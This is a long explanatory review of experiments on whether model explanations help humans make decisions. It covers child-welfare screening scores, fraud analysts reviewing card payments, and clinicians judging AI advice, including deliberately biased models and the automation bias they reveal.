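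The Allegheny score predicts the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. Even with a perfect explanation of it, a screener would not know whether the child was safe that night, and could still be criticised for overriding the tool too often. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) concludes that systemic issues can determine how staff make decisions, and recommends studying decision-making in the workplace, where staff face organisational pressures and are short of time and resources.

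The two bodies of work disagree about the prediction target. Zytek and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the model was predicting something unhelpful, because its developers had designed it to provide relevant information. One of the developers was a co-author, so this is evidence of what they intended, but it is weak evidence that screeners found the prediction relevant, especially as one team said it did not know enough about the score to use it accurately. The Larimer screeners were also new to the model, whereas many in Allegheny had used theirs for years and had time to work out what they disagreed with.

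On this evidence, better explanations would probably fix the misunderstandings but not the larger problem in Allegheny. The county would also have to agree with its workers on what the score should predict and let them override it without fear. Larimer may have had more to gain from explanations alone, but nobody has shown that they helped there.

Testing this would require a measure of a good decision, and the obvious ones are flawed. Researchers often check whether a child whose case was screened in was later removed or reported again. But an investigation may get a family the help it needs and prevent both, which makes the right decision look like a mistake. Removal may be the best outcome for one child and the worst for another. It may also have nothing to do with the original report, such as when a single mother dies a year later. One Allegheny supervisor suggested counting only what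 happens within 90 days, which would exclude many unrelated events and come closer to measuring the immediate safety screeners try to judge.

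## Fraud analysts reviewing card payments

An online retailer usually learns later whether a payment was fraudulent, so researchers can measure whether explanations improve the decisions of the analysts who review suspicious payments. They have done so in two experiments with the same three professional analysts, retailer and model. In the first, explanations appeared to undo some of the harm caused by showing analysts the model's score. The second copied the analysts' working conditions more closely and found no evidence that explanations helped.

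The model gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves payments that score below 500, about 82 per cent of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3 per cent. Analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see payments the model is unsure about. Their screen shows details such as the billing and shipping addresses, the items bought, the location of the buyer's device and the history of the card or account.

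### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues had the analysts judge 1,300 past payments, half of them fraudulent. Several of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The analysts first saw only the payment's details, then the details with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case through the model's decision trees and attributes each change in the prediction to the input used at that step. All three explanations listed the six inputs with the largest attributions in the same layout, with inputs that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

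| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27% | 10% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 26% | 13% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31% | 12% | 45.7 |

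The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the payment details. Adding the fraud score saved about 15 seconds per payment but lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, to little better than a coin toss. Adding explanations appeared to recover between half and four fifths of the lost accuracy.

The apparent recovery was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says that all the explanation methods improved accuracy. Even the drop caused by the score was significant only by the experiment's lenient standard, which accepted a 10 per cent risk of finding an effect where none existed. The payments judged with the score were also harder. The published error rates imply that 53 per cent of them were fraudulent, against 46 per cent of those judged on details alone, and the analysts missed most fraud. With equal shares of fraud, the drop in accuracy would have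 been about 7 percentage points.

The evidence on speed is stronger, since the analysts were significantly faster in every condition that included the score. But they went through the stages in order, so practice may account for some of the difference.

The explanations also disagreed with one another, much as they did for the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their top six inputs. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs in its explanations. One input appeared in about 90 per cent of them, so an analyst could learn little from it about a particular payment.

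### A more realistic rerun

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024, first circulated in 2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with payments the analysts had not seen before. The team, which included several researchers from the first experiment, changed the parts of the design that differed from the analysts' real work and added controls.

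| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | About 50% | 15%, the actual rate among reviewed payments |
| Analyst's choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Control explanations | None | Random and irrelevant |
| Measure of a good decision | Accuracy and related error rates | Money lost through mistakes |

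The random explanations listed inputs picked by chance. The irrelevant ones listed facts that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. Both served as controls to test whether genuine explanations led to better decisions. If analysts decide just as well with random inputs as with SHAP's, SHAP's choice of inputs is not what helps them. Kaur and colleagues had instead used scrambled charts to test whether data scientists would notice a false explanation.

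### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a retailer loses more by blocking a regular customer's large order than by missing a small fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, which is the money lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what the retailer would have made with no mistakes. A lower figure is better. As a fraction, it is

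PDR = [Σ (β + δλ)v over blocked legitimate payments + Σ αv over missed frauds] ÷ [Σ (1 + λ)v over all legitimate payments],

where v is the value of the payment and λ is the customer's expected future worth as a multiple of it. When an analyst blocks a legitimate payment, β is the chance of losing that sale and δ is the chance of losing the customer for good. The sale is not always lost, because the customer may pay another way. The cost of each dollar of missed fraud is α. It is usually more than a dollar, because the retailer refunds the card's owner, loses the goods and pays a charge. It may also attract more fraud and face penalties from card processors.

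Suppose two analysts each review ten payments and make one mistake. In each set, the legitimate payments add up to $2,000. With illustrative values of α = 3, β = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, a blocked legitimate payment has a weight of 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6, and the possible revenue is $2,000 × (1 + 1) = $4,000.

| Analyst's only mistake | Weighted loss | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a $20 fraud | 3 × $20 = $60 | 60 ÷ 4,000 = 1.5% |
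| Blocks a $500 legitimate purchase | 0.6 × $500 = $300 | 300 ÷ 4,000 = 7.5% |

Both analysts are 90 per cent accurate, but the second one's mistake costs five times as much. Amarasinghe and colleagues set λ at 3 and otherwise used the same values as here, so the two mistakes would cost 0.75 per cent and 5 per cent. They based the values on the data and on conversations with the analysts after the experiment, and report that their findings held when they varied the values.

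The measure has a drawback, which is that a few large payments can dominate it. Even 500 payments may give only a rough estimate.

### Results of the second experiment

Explanations did not significantly improve dollar regret, accuracy or any other measure of correct decisions, compared with showing the score alone.

| Information shown | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
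|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random explanations | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

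This time the score made analysts more accurate as well as faster. Their accuracy improved mainly because they blocked fewer legitimate payments. They caught about the same share of fraud as before, and because missed fraud is so expensive, dollar regret hardly changed.

SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per payment compared with the score alone, and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Both slowdowns remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between analysts and for payment value. The analysts felt more confident in their decisions with these explanations, but their decisions were no better. Random and irrelevant explanations led to similar dollar regret and accuracy.

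The times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each escalated payment, to represent the senior analyst's work. Without the penalty, the averages would be about 44 seconds with details only, 38 with the score, 42 to 49 with real explanations, and 49 to 53 with random or irrelevant ones. So most of the time saved by showing the score came from fewer escalations. Analysts also seem to have spent at least as long on meaningless explanations as on real ones.

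Analysts using LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest dollar regret, though neither difference from the score alone was statistically significant. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide when fraud is uncommon. Approving every payment would have been about 85 per cent accurate, better than the analysts in any condition, but would have let through all the fraud. If fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value, the dollar regret from doing so would have been about 13 per cent, worse than the analysts' in any condition.

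Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the experiment cannot rule out a small benefit. The analysts caught roughly eight fewer of these payments with real explanations than with the score alone, which could be chance or a real harm. But a retailer deciding whether to pay for explanations would want some evidence of a benefit, and the clearest effect was that SHAP and TreeInterpreter took up the analysts' time.

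### Why the two experiments disagreed

Amarasinghe and colleagues made all their changes at once, so nobody can say for certain how much each one mattered, but the share of fraud clearly mattered a lot. In the first experiment, analysts approved about three quarters of the payments they judged on details alone. That is sensible when fraud is uncommon, but it leads to many mistakes when half the payments are fraudulent. The middle column below recalculates accuracy for a sample with 15 per cent fraud, using the error rates from the first experiment.

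| Information shown | First experiment, as reported | First experiment, recalculated for 15% fraud | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

In the reported results, analysts who saw only the payment details were more accurate than those given any explanation. The recalculation uses the same decisions but reverses this result. The finding that analysts did best without the model therefore depended on an artificial mix of payments. The recalculation assumes that analysts would have behaved the same way if fraud had been less common, which is uncertain, but its figure for details alone is very close to the one from the second experiment.

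The share of fraud does not explain why analysts did poorly with the score alone, because that result is still the lowest after the recalculation. It came from about 200 payments, so chance could have moved it by up to seven points in either direction. The result matters because explanations were judged against it. In the second experiment, analysts did much better with the score alone, and there was no lost accuracy for explanations to recover.

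The conclusions also changed less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that Jesus and colleagues had attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported no such gain over the score alone. The first experiment hinted at a benefit, and the second did not confirm it.

Both experiments rightly included a condition with the score but no explanation. In the second experiment, analysts were between 12 and 22 seconds faster per payment with the score and an explanation than with the payment details alone. Without the score-only condition, that saving would have appeared to come from the explanations, when it actually came from the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment for leaving this condition out. That experiment found that five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerously low blood oxygen when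 they had a model's prediction together with SHAP explanations, but it could not show whether the explanations contributed anything.

### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Most experiments on explanations use proxy tasks, simplified substitutes for the user's real decision. In a common one, people predict the model's output. The fraud experiments are rare examples of application-grounded evaluation, which tests explanations on the real decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether the choice of task affects the results.

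Participants saw photographs of meals, with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

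People predicted the AI's answer correctly 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. But when they made their own judgements and the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with explanations based on similar meals and only 48 per cent with explanations based on ingredients. A designer who relied on the prediction test would have considered the two kinds equally good and missed the difference that mattered most for avoiding over-reliance.

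Buçinca and colleagues suggest that attention is the reason. People have to study the explanation to predict what an AI will say, but they can ignore it and save effort when making their own decision. A fraud analyst with a queue of payments has the same choice. The meal experiment used paid online volunteers with little at stake, so even its more realistic task was far from professional work. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 68 to 74 per cent, but the fraud analysts showed no such benefit.

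Explanations do not always appear useful in simplified tasks. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 undergraduates to judge whether a model had correctly flagged people in census data as high earners. The students were right 59 per cent of the time before they saw SHAP values and 61 per cent afterwards, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five points. This result agrees with the second fraud experiment, but establishing that required a test on analysts.

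A broader comparison supports the worry that weaker designs exaggerate the benefits. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experments with 7,706 participants who received AI advice with or without explanations. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, so the average person given an explanation did better than about 54 per cent of those given advice alone. The gain was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could have been chance, 0.11 in those with some concerns about bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, so the largest figure is uncertain. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people tried several conditions, as the fraud analysts did, so this evidence is separate from theirs.

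Some researchers now propose replacing the human participants as well. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) prompts AI models to pretend to be participants in a user study. This could be a cheap way to discard bad designs early. But a model processes everything in its prompt, so it is a poor test of whether a busy analyst would skip the explanation.

Designers can also, with little effort, find out what people get wrong before designing an explanation for them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that tasks differ widely in how much explanations can improve people's performance. It recommends first trying the task on a few people without explanations. The fraud analysts had plenty of room to improve, since they missed about half the fraud even with the score. The explanations may have failed to help them because the six inputs mostly referred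 to details already on the screen.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, report that experts did better at visual inspections when they had heat maps. An inspector can look at the marked spot and see whether it has a defect, but a fraud analyst who reads that the shipping address raised the score still has to work out whether anything is wrong with the address.

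### What the analysts asked for

In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked for more context about the listed inputs, such as how these had corresponded to past decisions, so that they could learn when to trust the inputs. They also wanted the software to use the explanation to rearrange the screen and bring the relevant details forward, which would reduce their reading instead of adding to it.

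The analysts also said that they normally get feedback on their decisions and learn from it, but that they spent too little time with each kind of explanation for that to happen. With regular feedback, they might equally have learned to use SHAP well or to ignore it. The comparison between SHAP and the random and irrelevant explanations is not entirely fair, because SHAP came first and the others came last, when the analysts had already had time to discover that explanations were not much help.

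Only three analysts were available for this retailer's system, so the researchers could not assign different people to different conditions. The findings cover one retailer, one model and one way of displaying attributions. Another merchant's analysts might see fewer details on screen and benefit more from a summary.

Other teams have tried explanations closer to what analysts ask for. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020) describes a model that explains its score with suspicious patterns from a list drawn up with fraud analysts. The analysts also record which patterns they noticed in each payment, and the model trains on these records. The assistant in *Enhancing Trust and Safety in Digital Payments* (2024) uses a language model to give reviewers reasons for and against treating a payment as a scam, followed by a verdict.

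The Singapore bank OCBC has since put written explanations into daily use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its system for finding money mules, people whose accounts are used to move stolen money. A language model turns the ten largest SHAP values into a short written account for the analyst. The researchers say SHAP plots slow analysts down and require statistical knowledge, and analysts said the written version took less mental effort. The share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed as mules rose from 61 per cent under the old system to 89 per cent under the new one, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month.

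These figures are good evidence that the new system finds more mules, but weak evidence that the explanations help. The old system used fixed rules and the new one uses a machine-learning model, so better detection could account for the whole improvement. The analysts also read the written account before deciding which alerts count as confirmed, so a persuasive account could lead them to confirm a mistaken alert, which would raise the success rate. To separate the two effects, the bank could show the written accounts for a random half of the alerts and have investigators who had not read them check the outcomes.

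## Clinicians given AI advice with explanations

Regulators and developers hope that explanations will protect patients, because a doctor who can see why a model made a recommendation may notice when it is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical software as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers have tested this hope by deliberately giving clinicians some bad advice. Doctors usually rejected advice that was wildly wrong, but there is little sign that explanations were the reason. When the mistakes were plausible, clinicians often followed the advice with or without an explanation.

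### Where intensive-care doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors pay more attention to explanations when the AI's advice is dangerous. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

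The doctor examined the patient and prescribed doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A large screen then displayed doses presented as an AI's recommendation, and the doctor confirmed or changed the prescription. The recommendation was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, without a real AI. They made the unsafe ones extreme because nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis, so smaller errors would have been open to dispute.

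Four explanations appeared alongside each recommendation:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect on the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model during training

The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was in fixations on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

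The study was too small to settle whether doctors consult explanations more when the advice is dangerous. The rise from 75 to 94 was about 25%, but the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect a difference of that size reliably. The analysis excluded some doctors because the glasses could not track their pupils.

Looking at the explanations more might not have helped, because for a given patient they were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. At best, a doctor could have noticed that they did not fit an extreme dose. Every doctor also saw all four explanations every time, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors would have decided differently with the recommendation alone.

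The doctors looked at the explanations between three and six times as often as chance would predict, allowing for how much of their view each one filled. But they blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output and 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, monitor and chart. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have concentrated less on the AI's output than on the clinical information.

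Afterwards the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how often they had looked at it. The past cases scored only 1.4, although they drew the most attention for their size. The number of looks is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because the past cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a chart, and a doctor may get everything she needs from a chart in one glance.

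### How doctors rejected unsafe doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions from the same simulation. It covers all 38 doctors who took part, including the 19 without usable eye-tracking data. After each patient, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

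The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The report's abstract says 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations, but that includes cases where the doctor didn't stop the recommendation and only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The colleague would probably have stopped it. Excluding those cases, the doctors let through about 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations.

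The eye-tracking data give no sign that explanations helped the doctors catch the rest. After seeing unsafe advice, the doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the monitor or the chart to work out what was wrong. This is probably because they had already examined the patient and decided on a dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out at once. Comparing the advice with their own decision would work less well if the advice were only moderately wrong, or if it appeared before they had formed a view. Festor and colleagues accept that their extreme examples may have made doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they would be in practice.

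Colleagues may have been a more important safeguard than the explanations. Doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any advice and in 57 per cent after they saw unsafe advice. But in one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and persuaded two junior doctors to accept an unsafe dose they had intended to stop.

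### A biased model with a heat map

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared AI advice with and without explanations, which the simulation had not done. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The analysis covers 457 people who completed at least one case in an online survey.

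Each case described a hospitalized patient with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working well enough. Participants saw the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and chest X-ray, then judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) was a cause.

The participants judged two cases without help and six with a model's estimate of how likely each disease was. The model was sound in three of those six cases, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the estimates alone and 226 to see them with saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the X-ray.

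| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The sound model helped clinicians a little, and they did best when it came with heat maps. But the maps added only 1.5 points, and the two confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the evidence that the maps helped is weak. Practice may also explain part of the gain over the baseline, because clinicians always saw the cases without AI first.

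The biased model did much more harm than the sound model did good. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes zero, so the heat maps may have had no effect, and even at the upper end more than a third of the loss would have remained.

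The estimated gains from the heat maps were small and nearly the same for the biased model and the sound one. If the heat maps had exposed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased model.

The table also gives a rough idea of how often the advice could be biased before the AI made a hospital's clinicians less accurate overall. With heat maps, the gains and losses cancel out when the advice is biased in about a third of cases, since 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1) = 33 per cent. Without heat maps, they cancel out at about a fifth, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20 per cent. The difference between these limits comes from small effects that could be chance, so it is a poor reason to rely on the maps. If a model is biased against older patients, they will also bear most of the mistakes even when overall accuracy improves.

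### Why clinicians did not act on the heat maps

The University of Michigan describes a biased model that the researchers had trained to estimate a patient's age but presented to clinicians as a pneumonia detector. Its heat map highlighted the bones, which lose density with age, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered such heat maps obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

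In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, most students did notice when a display showed that a classifier was using snow to recognise wolves. But those students had studied machine learning, saw ten predictions together and had to judge the classifier, whereas the clinicians had to judge a patient and each saw only three cases with a biased model.

Many of the clinicians also had no reason to suspect the model, since nearly 67 per cent did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. A clinician who assumes the model is competent could easily take highlighted bones as a sign that it had found something she had missed. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

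Even a clinician who understood the map would still have had to make a diagnosis. The highlighted bones are good evidence that the model's reasoning is unsound, but they don't show whether the patient has pneumonia, and an 85-year-old patient may well have it. The clinician would have to disregard the model's estimate and start again from the X-ray and laboratory results.

Even specialists find it hard to reject wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very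 experienced ones. The tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it is called automation bias.

Jabbour and colleagues tested one kind of explanation in a web survey, and their participants were younger than the average hospital clinician. Radiologists might have read the maps better, and people might take more care with real patients. The researchers suggest that clinicians may need training with explanations, or that a written description might work better than a picture, but they did not test either remedy in the experiment.

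### Useful to the clinician, or only liked

Clinicians often like explanations that do not help them tell good advice from bad. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to review predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Each clinician saw ten real cases with three kinds of explanation: SHAP charts, if-then rules and a Bayesian network, which is a type of model that people can read directly. They preferred the SHAP charts, mainly because these were simple.

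The clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions on average, even though half were wrong and they knew that some would be. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with 72 per cent of the wrong ones. The correct cases came first, which may have encouraged them to trust the system. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, and those doctors may sometimes have chosen poorly. The study had no group without explanations, so it shows that explanations failed to prevent over-reliance but not that they caused it.

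The clinicians generally thought that the explanations they found easier to understand would also help them make a proper decision. The SHAP charts looked much less effective when judged by how often clinicians agreed with wrong predictions, so a designer who measured only these two opinions would have overestimated how well the charts worked.

The mismatch between opinion and behaviour can also run the other way. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, a 2025 study of specialists who analyse sleep recordings, cites work by Gaube and colleagues suggesting that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice but rely on it anyway. The study therefore treats what clinicians say they would do as an unreliable guide to what they do.

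*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found the same split across 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Attribution methods, which include most heat maps, often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and performance. Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence methodologically fragile, and they treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

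In some experiments, attribution helped. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites one by Prinster and colleagues, in which explanations that marked features of the X-ray improved radiologists' accuracy more than comparisons with typical cases did. It also cites a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions also hurt less experienced readers the most, so whether the advice is right may matter most for them.

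An explanation can improve average accuracy while making the AI's mistakes harder to catch. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate than those with the AI's output alone, but overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. This can happen when the AI is right most of the time, because the errors clinicians avoid by following good advice more often can outnumber the errors they make by following bad advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

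### Evidence cards that point back to the X-ray

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment with explanations that showed people where to check the advice. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, recruited 56 people with clinical training (26 medical students, 18 resident physicians and 12 attending physicians). The participants looked at 24 chest X-rays and decided whether each showed a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in six cases.

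Half of the participants could click a button to open an evidence card. The other half had the same screen without the button. The card named a region of the X-ray and a sign to look for there, such as blunting of the sharp angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. It contained no diagnosis, heat map or confidence score.

The table gives the results for the six X-rays with wrong advice.

| When the advice was wrong | Without cards | With cards |
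|---|---|---|
| Moves of the gaze between the advice and the X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Seconds spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 | 5.12 |
| Accepted the advice without any recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Correctly rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

People with evidence cards compared the advice with the X-ray more often and looked at the X-ray for longer. Both effects were statistically significant, and both were larger when the advice was wrong. The share of time they spent on the X-ray hardly changed, so the cards seem to have slowed them down overall without changing how they divided their attention across the screen.

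The experiment did not show that the cards made people more accurate. Each group received wrong advice in about 168 cases, and the group with cards rejected it in about nine more cases than the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. Both groups also did poorly, given that the question had only two possible answers and tossing a coin would have rejected half of the wrong advice.

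People may look more because they are confused or because they are checking carefully. The researchers also gave everyone the same advice on each X-ray, so the X-rays with wrong advice may have been harder to read. This weakens any comparison between right and wrong advice, but it matters less for the comparison in the table, because people with and without cards saw the same six X-rays. However, the groups were not perfectly matched, since 15 of the 28 people with cards were students, compared with 11 of the 28 without.

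People may have used the evidence cards because, unlike the biased heat maps, the cards named the place where a doctor would expect to find the evidence. A heat map shows which part of the X-ray influenced the model's output, and if the model is bad, this may be the wrong part. Someone who followed the card could examine the X-ray and answer the medical question without having to work out whether the model's reasoning was sound. This fits the general argument that explanations help when they make the answer easy to check.

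It probably also helped that the X-ray was on the same screen as the advice, whereas an intensive-care doctor checking a dose had to go back to a chart, a monitor and a patient. The wrong advice about X-rays was also designed to be plausible, so people had a reason to look again. The intensive-care doctors could reject an absurd dose immediately, which would explain why they stopped 83 per cent of unsafe advice without much checking.

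Supporting evidence can make people's decisions worse if they do not check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted the model's correct advice 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent with one. But physicians whose first answer was right resisted the model's incorrect advice 92 per cent of the time without a citation and only 35 per cent with one.

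The answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, such as how convincing they sounded. Still, physicians resisted wrong advice much less often when it came with a citation, which suggests that many took the citation itself as a reason to trust the answer. A physician has to find and read a cited document, whereas the evidence card pointed to something already in front of her.

### Time pressure and explanations on demand

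A busy clinician may not have time for even a good explanation. Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. The model estimates the risk from seven blood measurements. The researchers showed the interviewees one patient's result with three explanations and briefly introduced each one.

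| Explanation | Ranked first by | What interviewees liked | What they disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar chart | 12 of 15 | Quick to read, and covered all the measurements | Unfamiliar units, no normal ranges |
| Counterfactual table | 1 of 15 | Good for exploring "what if" questions | Too many numbers, unrealistic changes |
| Rule based on two measurements | 2 of 15 | Understandable in seconds | Told specialists what they already knew |

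Speed was one of the main reasons for preferring the bar chart. Seven interviewees found the counterfactual table too dense or slow to read, and one objected that "physicians need to decide quickly and serve many patients". Several also wanted to see how a measurement had changed over time. One cardiologist said he learned little from a risk of 83 per cent, but would call the patient immediately if he knew the risk had risen tenfold.

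The counterfactual table also caused a potentially dangerous misunderstanding. Its three rows described separate hypothetical versions of the patient, but six interviewees initially read them as measurements taken over time. Since the table was meant to show how the risk could be lower, someone who made this mistake might conclude that the patient was already recovering. Clear labels could probably prevent this misreading.

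Labels would not fix the suggestions themselves. One scenario included a sodium level that a cardiologist called "incompatible with life". Another implied that raising the patient's haemoglobin would reduce the risk, and the cardiologist worried that a colleague might respond by giving an inappropriate blood transfusion. The software had calculated which changes would alter the model's output, and those changes would not necessarily help the patient.

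Eleven interviewees commented positively on whether the SHAP chart helped them know when to trust the model. Ten noted that the chart agreed with their own clinical judgement, and one said that it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". These comments don't show that the model was reliable. The researchers had built the model from only 173 sets of results and considered it unfit for clinical use, and the chart showed neither fact. The interviewees were giving their opinions of a prototype, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

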